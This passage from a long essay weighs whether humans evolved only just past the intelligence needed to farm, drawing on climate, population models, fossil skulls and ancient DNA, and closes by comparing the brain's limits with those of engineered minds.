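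The part about crops is persuasive, but fossil evidence undermines the part about the gene. *Homo sapiens* fossils from the Israeli caves of Skhul and Qafzeh are around 100,000 years old, so some people had reached the Levant before the gene is supposed to have made this possible, though they may have been few and may not have stayed.

The best reason for caution is that many people in Australia and much of western North America were still foraging when Europeans arrived, more than 11,000 years into the Holocene. They had modern brains, a calm climate and land that looks suitable for farming. It is therefore not very surprising that nobody farmed during ten thousand calm years of the last interglacial, especially when there were far fewer people in the world. Suppose that people in the last interglacial had a 50 per cent chance of never farming even if they were clever enough. Their failure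 to farm would then be only twice as likely if they lacked the ability, so someone who began by thinking it 50 per cent likely that they lacked it should raise that to 67 per cent.

### Whether the near-minimum claim survives a wait

Supporters of the near-minimum claim can accept most of this, because glacial cycles are short compared with the time intelligence took to evolve. Over the last million years, a cycle has lasted about 96,000 years, about 2 per cent of the 5 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If a species becomes clever enough at a random point in the cycle, it waits about 48,000 years on average for the next warm period, and it will not evolve very far in that time.

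On the scale used earlier, where the threshold is 100, a steady rise of one point every 50,000 years would add at most about two points during such a wait. A rise of one point every 10,000 years could add almost ten.

This reply works only if a species uses the first warm period after it becomes clever enough. If the people of the last interglacial were clever enough but something else held them back, the wait was at least one full glacial cycle longer. If the earliest *Homo sapiens* were already clever enough, the wait was close to 300,000 years, and it could have been longer still, because an earlier species may have crossed the threshold.

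The reply also drops the premise it was meant to defend, that intelligence was the last thing missing. It requires only that intelligence arrived within a glacial cycle or two of everything else. This is more plausible, but the date of the first farms isn't enough to establish it. We would also need to know whether people 130,000 years ago could have farmed, and how fast intelligence was changing.

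### When more people can replace better brains

Knowledge may also have been missing. Richerson and Boyd argue in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* that the ability to build up culture evolved over several hundred thousand years, and that large, complex societies came only afterwards. If this is right, people could have been intelligent enough to farm long before they knew how.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, gave a model of how the size of a group affects what it knows in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to learn a skill from whoever is best at it. Most do worse than their teacher, by a typical amount *α*. But the results vary, with a spread *β*, so now and then somebody does better. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

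−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is what the group loses through bad copying. The second grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include a learner who surpasses the teacher. Skill therefore improves only if the group has more than

*N\** = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

people who can learn from one another. For a skill with *α*/*β* = 7, this is about 600 people. For a harder one with *α*/*β* = 9, it is about 4,500. A group that shrinks below the necessary size gradually loses the skill, even though its members are as clever as before.

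Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argued that its few thousand inhabitants lost skills such as making bone tools and warm fitted clothing because there were too few people to maintain them. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009) to many small groups that exchange members. In their simulations, denser populations and more movement between groups helped people keep complex skills. The researchers also used genetic data to estimate past populations, and found that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was when similar modern behaviour first appeared there. The two regions could therefore have reached the same stage at very different times without any difference in intelligence.

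Critics doubt both the model and its evidence. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argue in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that the effect appears only under implausible conditions. It depends heavily on everyone being able to find and copy the best teacher, and a child who learns from a parent gains little from having many experts elsewhere. They also say that the archaeological record and studies of recent foragers don't fit the predictions. In Tasmania, people may have dropped some tools because they no longer needed them. But in 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools from ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Population size probably matters, but it's not clear that it matters enough to explain when farming began.

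If they do matter, a larger group can partly make up for less intelligent members, so the minimum intelligence each person needs falls as the group grows. Suppose that cleverer people copy more accurately, so that *α* is smaller. Reducing *α*/*β* from 7 to 4.7 lowers the necessary group from about 600 people to about 60. Cutting copying losses by a third therefore has about the same effect as making the group ten times larger.

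Humans could therefore have been intelligent enough for a long time but too few. But in the model, a larger population helps only so much. With *α*/*β* = 20, a species would need about 270 million members learning from one another, more than any foraging ape could find food for. Each tenfold increase in population helps by the same fixed amount, so numbers can make up for a slight shortfall in intelligence but probably not a large one. How much less intelligent a species could be and still manage depends on how copying improves with intelligence, which nobody has measured across species.

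The effects of climate and population size are also hard to separate. A good climate feeds more people, a larger population keeps more knowledge, and that knowledge lets people get more food. The end of the glacial period may have led to farming mainly by increasing the number of people in contact with one another.

### The species that never farmed

Neanderthals are the most interesting case, because their brains were as large as ours. They made complicated stone tools and used fire, and died out about 40,000 years ago without ever farming. *Homo sapiens* had lived through the same interglacial and much of the same glacial period, and hadn't farmed by then either, so the fact that Neanderthals never farmed is no reason to think they were less intelligent. Their DNA suggests that they lived in small, isolated groups with a good deal of inbreeding, conditions in which Henrich's model predicts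 little progress.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives. Researchers still dispute whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If it did, they may have needed only to be left alone until the Holocene to develop a technological civilisation.

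*Homo erectus* is better evidence that there is a threshold somewhere below us. They had hands like ours, walked upright on land, and survived for well over a million years. Many warm periods gave them the chance to settle down, yet even the design of their stone handaxes changed very little. Small populations can explain a slow start, but it is hard to believe that they explain so little change over so long a time. However, *Homo erectus* had much smaller brains than ours, so they show only that a large reduction in intelligence is enough to prevent civilisation, while the near-minimum claim requires that a modest reduction would be enough.

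Other intelligent animals lack so many things that their failure to build cities says little about how intelligent a builder has to be.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and leaves, but they have to do it with a beak, and a bird that flies can't carry a heavy toolkit. Parrots are better off in some ways, since many can hold things in their feet, learn sounds from one another and live for decades. But they also have to stay light, and neither bird can control fire. There is little sign that either teaches its young as human parents do, by correcting mistakes and breaking a task into parts.

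Dolphins have long lives and large brains, and some in Shark Bay, Australia, learn from their mothers to protect their snouts with sponges while they search the seabed. But they have neither hands nor fire, so even a dolphin much cleverer than any human would have trouble starting a technological civilisation.

Elephants live on land, remember places for decades and pass on some knowledge within the family. The trunk is strong and dexterous, but an elephant has only one, and holding a stone while striking it with another takes two hands. Elephants also need a great deal of food and usually have one calf every few years, so they can't form dense settlements.

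Octopuses have eight flexible arms to work with, but most die within a few years, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. A young octopus therefore has no parent to learn from. Because what its mother learned is lost when she dies, octopuses can't build up a cumulative culture, however clever each one is.

Humans may differ from these animals more in their combination of abilities than in any one ability. Mills and colleagues point out that researchers have found individual human abilities throughout the animal kingdom. Wolves and dogs, for example, follow another's gaze. They also cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without precursors in other species. This makes it less likely that other animals lack a long list of the necessary abilities, but a precursor of language is still far short of the language needed to explain irrigation to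 a child.

### Very improbable steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed the hard-steps model, in which intelligent life required several very improbable changes. Carter was struck that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars burn out, we should expect to be on a young planet. If it usually takes far longer, almost no planets will produce it, and those that do will mostly produce it late.

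The mathematics is simple. For *n* steps that each have a very low chance of happening in any given period, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. On the few planets that succeed within a habitable time *τ*, the last step comes on average at

*τ* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

With one hard step and a *τ* of 10 billion years, the step would finish on average after 5 billion years, close to the Earth's present age. This is why Carter thought there were only one or two hard steps. Newer estimates suggest the Earth may become uninhabitable about a billion years from now, which makes *τ* about 5.6 billion years. Five steps would then finish on average after about 4.7 billion years, and humans appeared after about 4.6 billion.

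Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, averaging 840 million years apart. This supports the model, but people chose the candidates partly because they looked like major turning points, and one can usually find a few turning points at suitable intervals.

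But Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. An event can look unique because other lineages that did the same thing died out and left no trace, or because the first to succeed took all the available room. Conditions on Earth may also have caused the delay. People need at least about half of today's level of oxygen to live permanently in a place, and an open fire needs nearly nine tenths. The air reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. If earlier steps also had to wait for suitable conditions, humans could have appeared late without being improbable. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and conditions on Earth could themselves have depended on unlikely events.

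This dispute has limited bearing on the bottleneck, because the model's timescale is hundreds of millions of years and a glacial cycle lasts about a fifty-thousandth of the Earth's history. The human brain could have been extremely unlikely to evolve even if people who had one then waited 200,000 years for a good climate.

Mills and colleagues do, however, make a useful distinction. They expect a change to happen rarely, perhaps once, if it has to overcome an obstacle inside the organism. If the obstacle is the environment, they expect several lineages that are already prepared to make the change at about the same time once conditions become suitable. The comparison with farming is loose because farming is learned, but its history looks much more like the second case. People on several continents began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after an environmental change that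 affected all of them.

### What one civilisation can show

Farming began independently at least seven times, and these cases are good evidence about climate and crops because both differed from place to place. They amount to only one trial of intelligence, because every known farming society belongs to the same species. They show that modern humans don't farm without a calm climate, but not whether a species 10 per cent less intelligent would have farmed in the same valleys a few thousand years later.

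It is not quite certain that technological civilisation has arisen only once on Earth. Mills and colleagues mention the argument that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no trace that geologists could recognise today. There is no reason to think one existed, but a lack of ruins would not rule it out.

The most useful new evidence would be a field or a grain store from the last interglacial, more than 110,000 years ago. It would show that people were already clever enough to farm, and that intelligence was not what held civilisation back afterwards. Signs that Neanderthals cultivated plants would damage the premise even more, because it would then be hard to say that only our own species had recently become able to farm.

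The premise would gain support if climate records from the Levant showed ten thousand calm, wet years in the last interglacial, and archaeologists found that many well-connected people had lived there at the time without farming. Climate and population size would then be poor explanations for the absence of farming. The premise would gain much more support if ancient DNA showed genes for learning or planning spreading separately in several parts of the world shortly before each began to farm. That would confirm an otherwise unlikely coincidence, that intelligence rose separately in each region just before farming began there.

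A valley where the weather stayed steady during the last glacial period would test the climate explanation. If people lived there for several thousand years among wild cereals and still only gathered them, then steady weather was not enough for farming to begin. Low carbon dioxide could still explain why they did not farm, so the best evidence would come from late in the period, when carbon dioxide was already rising.

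## How far evolution could have gone past the threshold

*Homo sapiens* may have existed for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed. How much this delay added to the overshoot depends on the rate at which intelligence was evolving, which is *v* in the overshoot formula. Researchers can't test the intelligence of ancient people directly, but they have measured the volume of fossil skulls and the genes in ancient bones, which both bear some relation to it.

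### The average rate from fossil skulls

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give an average braincase of 825 millilitres for four early African skulls of *Homo erectus* (some researchers call these *Homo ergaster*), and 1,330 for living humans. The African skulls are roughly 1.7 million years old, so the average growth since then is

(1,330 − 825) / 1,700 = 0.30 ml per thousand years.

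At that rate, brains would grow by 3.6 ml in 12,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, and by 89 ml in 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species. Brain size varies more than this among living people, with a standard deviation of 145 ml according to *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023). The expected growth is therefore about 0.025 standard deviations since farming began and 0.6 over the whole existence of our species. If you picked two living people at random, their brains would differ by more than 89 ml about two times in three.

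The best argument for the near-minimum claim is that even over the longest plausible delay between reaching the threshold and building a civilisation, evolution would have raised intelligence by less than the typical difference between two people chosen at random.

The result changes somewhat with the method. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, fitted a line with several bends to data from 985 skulls from the last 10 million years. In their fit, brains grew by about 4.5 per cent every 100,000 years from 1.5 million years ago until very recently. Over 300,000 years this comes to about 160 ml, or slightly more than one standard deviation.

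A bigger problem is that brains did not grow steadily. According to *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*, *Homo erectus* skulls from the last million years average about 883 ml, and the largest holds about 1,070 ml. Yet a skull from Bodo in Ethiopia, from around 600,000 years ago, holds about 1,250 ml. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* estimates that brains shrank on 10 of the 70 branches it covers in the primate family tree.

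The overshoot depends on the rate during the wait itself, when the fossils show no growth in brain volume. DeSilva and Fannin's team found no trend among 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago. If volume were a perfect measure of intelligence, *v* would have been about zero for almost the entire history of our species.

### Why volume is a weak measure

Brain volume is only a rough measure of intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of living people in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Albert Einstein's brain, at about 1,291 ml, was slightly smaller than average.

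Brain volume is probably more informative between species than within one. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that species with larger brains tend to have more neurons. But larger bodies also have larger brains, and fossil hunters usually find a skull without the skeleton that would show body size. Even the volume can be uncertain. Researchers measured one skull from Ngawi in Java at 870 ml using a cast in water, while others measured it at 959 ml using a digital scan.

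Brain volume is also a poor guide to behaviour. Tattersall and colleagues argue that making the first stone tools was perhaps the most important mental advance in human evolution, yet brains did not grow then or for some time afterwards. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The wiring of a brain evidently matters a great deal, and it leaves almost no trace in a skull. A species could become considerably more or less intelligent over 300,000 years without its brain volume changing.

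### What weak selection can do

Animal breeders predict the change in a trait with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the average of those who become parents (counting each parent once per child) minus the average of their whole generation. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the differences among individuals that comes from genes whose effects they pass on. *R*, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are 1 kg heavier than the flock's average, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation's fleeces will be about 0.4 kg heavier.

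For intelligence, suppose that the heritability is 0.5 and the selection differential is 0.01 standard deviations per generation. This is very weak selection. It would happen if a person one standard deviation above average had 2.02 surviving children instead of 2, which is one extra child for every fifty such people. Each generation then gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 standard deviations. With 25 years to a generation, 12,000 years is 480 generations, and the total shift is

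480 × 0.005 = 2.4 standard deviations.

This is the difference between an average person and someone in the top 1 per cent. So 12,000 years is long enough for evolution to matter. Anyone who thinks it didn't has to show that selection was even weaker than this or kept changing direction.

Living brains are about 3.5 of today's standard deviations larger than those early African ones, after about 68,000 generations. With the same heritability, this implies an average selection differential of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the example. Selection may have been that weak all along, or it may often have been much stronger but mostly cancelled out because its direction varied. An average over 1.7 million years can't distinguish these possibilities, although the second would make large changes in any particular 12,000 years much more likely.

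Selection as strong as in the example also cannot have continued for long. Over 300,000 years, it would have moved the average by 60 standard deviations, which is absurd.

### The dispute over shrinking brains

Researchers disagree about whether skulls from the last few thousand years show such a rapid change, in this case a decrease in brain size. In their 2021 analysis, DeSilva and colleagues found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, slowed about 1.5 million years ago, and turned into a decline only about 3,000 years ago. The fitted decline is about 11 per cent in 3,000 years, fifty times as fast as the fastest earlier growth. They suggest that people in large societies could rely on stored knowledge and group decisions, so each person needed less brain. They compare these societies to ant colonies, which also divide up their work. Smaller bodies can't fully explain the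 decline, because losing 5 kg of body weight would account for only about 22 ml of brain.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, object that the skulls are very unevenly spread over time, with more than half in the most recent 100-year category. Only 23 are between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, and these come from places as far apart as Algeria, England and China, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens* and used one average for each century, so that the huge recent collections no longer dominated. The decline then disappeared, with no significant trend over either the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000, and they concluded that brain size had been remarkably stable.

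In their 2023 reply, DeSilva and colleagues say that this averaging lets one odd skull from a poorly sampled century count as much as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed 307 badly documented skulls, added others, and made a simpler comparison between Pleistocene and recent skulls. The Pleistocene skulls average 1,458 ml. Recent people average 1,304 ml in their own sample and 1,349 ml in an older worldwide sample of 5,288 skulls, so brains have shrunk by about 100 to 150 ml. They also list 19 studies from the last 90 years that report a decrease, averaging 8.5 per cent.

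The shrinkage is probably real, because the simple comparison doesn't depend on the few skulls from the period in between. But the date of 3,000 years ago does depend on them, and Villmoare and Grabowski are right to distrust it. (Fossils could also exaggerate the loss if large, thick skulls survive burial better.)

A loss of 130 ml since the end of the Pleistocene is about 11 ml per thousand years, nearly forty times the average rate of growth since early *Homo erectus*. Some of this loss may be due to poor childhood diets rather than genes. Even so, the long-term average was a bad guide to the change over this period.

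If smaller brains meant lower intelligence, the shrinkage would be the measured decline that Crabtree's argument lacks. But *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* notes that culture and technology advanced while brains were getting smaller. Accumulated knowledge could explain that advance even if people had become somewhat less able, so it doesn't show that intelligence held steady, only that any loss was too small to stop civilisation.

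### What ancient DNA adds

Genes allow a more direct test for selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They looked for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common.

The main difficulty is migration, because when newcomers replace much of a population, thousands of variants change in frequency even though none of them helped anyone survive. The researchers therefore predicted each person's variants from how closely that person was related to everyone else in the study, then tested whether adding the date at which the person lived improved the prediction. This correction removes what otherwise seems to be overwhelming evidence of selection on variants linked to height.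 Earlier studies seem to have corrected too little for migration, since only 18 of the 38 locations in the genome that they had reported as under selection passed the new test.

Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores to study traits that depend on many genes. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with an outcome in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

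Migration could still have misled the researchers, so they repeated the schooling analysis with weights from East Asian studies, which the history of migration in Europe cannot have distorted in the same way. They still found the rise, and they also found it, though much less clearly, with weights from studies that compare members of the same family, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home.

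These scores imperfectly predict differences in schooling or test results within the modern populations studied. They do not measure the intelligence of ancient people or support comparisons of intelligence between populations. A variant's effects depend on the environment, and there were no schools 8,000 years ago. The same variants may have spread for other reasons. Akbari and colleagues found that many of the variants linked to more schooling are also linked to a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how bodies handled a new diet.

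Still, the result makes it hard to assume that nothing relevant changed after farming began. The score for test results moved by about 0.0019 standard deviations per generation, more than a third of the pace in the breeder's example. (This compares only the speeds, since a standard deviation of the score is not a standard deviation of intelligence.)

We can't project this pace back over the long wait before farming, because thirty times 10,000 years would give a rise of 22 standard deviations. Akbari and colleagues also argue that if as many variants had been under constant selection of this strength for tens of thousands of years, everybody in one part of the world should now have many variants that nobody in another part has. Geneticists have found only a handful of such variants, so selection must have been weaker in earlier times, or have changed direction often.

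Some of the changes in the direction of selection are visible. One variant that makes people much more vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. In Iceland, selection has lowered the schooling score over the past century, whereas the long-term trend was upward.

### When a larger brain stops paying

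A simple explanation for the lack of any trend in *Homo sapiens* skulls before farming is that the advantages of a larger brain no longer outweighed the disadvantages. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, according to *How minimal is our intelligence?*. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at around the age of five the brain takes more than 40 per cent of the energy a child needs, and that the body grows slowly during these years as a result.

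Larger brains also make birth more dangerous. A baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, and before modern medicine many women and babies died because of this. Human babies are born with most of their brain growth still to come, which makes birth easier but leaves them helpless for years. A long childhood gives people time to learn, but it also makes them more likely to die before having children, and it leaves their parents with several dependants to feed at once.

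Suppose that an extra 50 ml of brain raises the number of surviving children by 3 per cent through better foraging, and lowers it by 1 per cent through hunger and difficult births. Brains will grow, but they will stop growing if the next 50 ml raises the number by 2 per cent and also lowers it by 2 per cent. Cleverer people may still find more food, but they no longer leave more descendants, so *S* is zero in the breeder's equation and average intelligence does not rise, however heritable it is.

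The skulls fit this explanation well. Neanderthal cranial capacity averaged 1,459 ml in the sample from DeSilva and Fannin's team, almost exactly the same as that of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, although the two lineages had been mostly separate for more than half a million years. Similar disadvantages of larger brains could have stopped both at about the same size. Some evidence from other mammals also suggests that such disadvantages can cause brains to evolve to a smaller size. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) attributes smaller brains in rodents at high elevation partly to the energy that brain tissue uses.

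An argument from genetics leads to a similar conclusion. *How minimal is our intelligence?* mentions "Algernon's Law", the idea that a gene variant that raised intelligence without any drawback would already have spread to everyone. If several variants of a gene are still common, the ones that raise intelligence probably have some drawback.

If the demands of food and childbirth stopped intelligence from rising long before farming began, humans did not move further past the threshold in the meantime. But the first-threshold argument then no longer gives a reason to place humans near the threshold, because there is no obvious reason why the level set by those demands should be close to the level farming requires. It could easily be far above. Only the weaker form of the near-minimum claim remains, in which the threshold fell to the human level.

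### Competition with other people

Competition between people may also have favoured intelligence far beyond what technology required. A forager who can already find most of the roots in a valley gains little from being cleverer, but someone competing for mates and allies benefits from being cleverer than their rivals. If everyone becomes more intelligent, nobody is better off, but falling behind is as harmful as before. Such an arms race continues until extra intelligence does more harm than good, and by then a species could have been capable of farming for a very long time.

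The evidence usually given is that primates in larger groups have larger brains. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* describes this as the basis of Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, that keeping track of many relationships requires a large brain. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. *Shrunken Social Brains?* cites work in which diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. The same paper adds that human brains became smaller just when people were settling in ever larger groups, whereas a simple version of the hypothesis predicts that they would have grown.

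Tattersall and colleagues think brain growth was too irregular for competition within species to have caused it. Brains also grew separately in at least three human lineages at the same time, so the researchers expect some influence that acted on all of them. The irregularity is a fair objection, but an arms race within a species could pause when food ran short and resume when it became plentiful. The parallel growth is less of a problem, because all three lineages were social and each could have had its own arms race.

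González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss their model, which tests the causes of brain size better than correlations can. It follows a female from birth as she divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which she uses to get food alone, with a partner, or in competition with others. The model uses measurements of how much energy brain tissue uses, and its predictions can be compared with the brain and body sizes of six human species.

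In an earlier version, which González-Forero published with Andy Gardner in 2018, human-sized brains evolved when about 60 per cent of the challenges involved individuals dealing with the environment alone, 30 per cent involved cooperating to deal with it, and 10 per cent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals mattered little, which counts against an arms race within the group. In the later work, large brains are a by-product of selection for fertility, because the genes that affect fertility also affect how much energy the brain receives. But the model leaves out a lot (its females reproduce by cloning themselves, for example), and matching the fossils shows only that its causes could have been the real ones.

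Culture may have been a stronger influence than rivalry. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues propose in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) that brains grew to store and manage knowledge, including knowledge learned from others. A larger brain is then a net advantage only if there is enough to learn. If so, intelligence would have grown roughly in step with technology and gone only a little past the threshold.

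Even if there was an arms race, it may have produced mainly social skills. Someone who is good at detecting lies may not be good at designing irrigation, so a large overshoot in social intelligence could have come with only a small one in technical intelligence.

### Telling the three accounts apart

The three accounts predict different histories for the time before farming.

| | Intelligence rose slowly and steadily | Costs stopped the rise | Social competition drove it up |
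|---|---|---|---|
| **Genes that affect learning, before farming** | Weak selection, mostly in one direction | No overall trend once the rise had stopped | Strong selection until costs stopped it |
| **When food became more plentiful** | Little change | A rise to a new level, if better foraging still paid | A rapid rise, even if foraging no longer improved |
| **Where rivals were few** | No difference | No difference, given the same food | Lower intelligence |
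| **Overshoot when farming began** | Small, unless the wait was very long | Any size, depending on where the rise stopped | Probably large |

The unchanging skull sizes are evidence against a slow, steady rise, at least in brain volume. They are consistent with both of the other accounts, because an arms race also ends when further growth does more harm than good. To distinguish the two, we would need to compare populations with similar food but different amounts of competition. Small, isolated islands have fewer rivals, but they also have less food. The island species *Homo floresiensis* had a tiny brain, but its body was tiny too.

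Ancient DNA could be a much better test for a slow rise than skulls are. If variants linked to learning were already becoming steadily more common 40,000 years ago, *v* was above zero during the wait and the overshoot could be considerable. If they showed no trend until farming began and then started to change, farming probably altered what selection favoured. Akbari and colleagues' data go back only 18,000 years and cover one part of the world. In Whale's article *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, one of the study's leaders, asks whether East Asia, East Africa and the Americas will show similar patterns. He also accepts that ancient DNA can't reach the period between one and two million years ago, which he considers the most important in human evolution.

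Living people provide some evidence about evolution over the last 40,000 years. Children whose grandparents lived by foraging have become doctors, engineers and pilots, although their ancestors never farmed. People can therefore learn modern technology without their ancestors having gone through whatever selection farming brought. Learning a technology is easier than inventing it, so this doesn't show that foragers were far above the threshold. But it makes it unlikely that evolutionary changes in the last 12,000 years made a technological civilisation possible.

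## How much more capable than a human brain a mind could be

Food shortages and difficult births may have stopped human brains from evolving to be larger, but neither constraint applies to a computer, which can take its energy from a power station. Most of the brain's other limits also come from neurons or the human body, so they are poor evidence of a limit on engineered minds.

### The brain's limits, one by one

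An average human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and has a volume of about 1,350 millilitres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. It is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, although Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the number could be from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer on which language and planning largely depend. An engineered mind can fill a warehouse, but more parts don't automatically make it more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain.

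The human brain runs on 15 to 25 watts. An ape that has to find its own food can't spare much more, but engineers can supply a machine with megawatts. The cost of electricity and the need to remove heat limit a machine's power too, but at a far higher level.

Signals in the brain travel far below the speed of light, the physical limit for any machine. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres per second, and many of the thin fibres inside the brain carry them at less than 10. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a continent could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

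Neurons also fire slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a typical rate of a few pulses per second in the cortex, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles per second. The chip isn't a billion times faster at thinking, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and a chip may need many operations to do the same. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, so the amount of hardware needed to match it is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

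People can keep only about four unrelated things in mind at once. They get around this by grouping things together, as a chess master does who sees a familiar formation of pieces as one item, or by writing things down. A machine's working memory can be as large as its designers can afford, and language models can already take in a whole book at once. (They may still overlook something on page 200.)

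The tightest limit seems to be how quickly people can take in information and act on it. Zheng and Meister estimate this rate at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, a good typist writes two words, or ten letters, a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. People are about equally slow when they only have to look, so finger speed doesn't explain the limit. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second.

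*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested, and Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks unconscious ones such as walking could have much higher rates. Even so, conscious learning is slow. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 70 years at 40 bits per second would take in about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary home internet connection of 100 megabits per second delivers in about five minutes.

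The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering, which includes brain implants, may never get round the speed limit on conscious thought. There is no obvious reason why an engineered mind would share that limit. It could also follow many lines of thought at once. People can't do this, and Meister considers the reason a deep mystery.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of software is that people can copy it. Raising and training a surgeon or a physicist takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once engineers have trained one artificial physicist, they can run as many copies as they have computers for.

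### Why a faster mind may not solve harder problems

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adapts an example from the writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. If the dog can't grasp that the pieces follow rules, thinking faster won't help it. Hutter (2012) makes a similar point about programs in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. If two programs always give the same answers but one is faster, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent.

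Speed helps when a mind already has a method that works but takes too long. The benefit depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a mind that becomes a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time. But if it has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so the same speedup allows only about 20 more choices. In chess, with about 30 possible moves in each position, a mind that checks every line of play could use that speedup to look only about four moves further ahead, two by each side.

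A better method can help more than any of this. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes almost a million additions, but someone who notices that the numbers form 500,000 pairs, each adding up to 1,000,001, needs only one multiplication.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh that intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. He adds that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an old Intel 286 processor could recognise live speech if it ran fast enough. The processor example works only because somebody has already written the speech recognition program. A dog may have nothing comparable to speed up, but a human mind does. A person who thought a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and could spend some of that time looking for better methods.

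### What the differences between people suggest

Intelligence varies a great deal among people with almost the same genes, and a simple model suggests that a much better combination of these genes is possible. Suppose that variants at *N* places in the genome affect intelligence, and that each place has a favourable and an unfavourable version, both equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, or 2*N* in all, and every favourable copy adds the same amount to intelligence regardless of the others.

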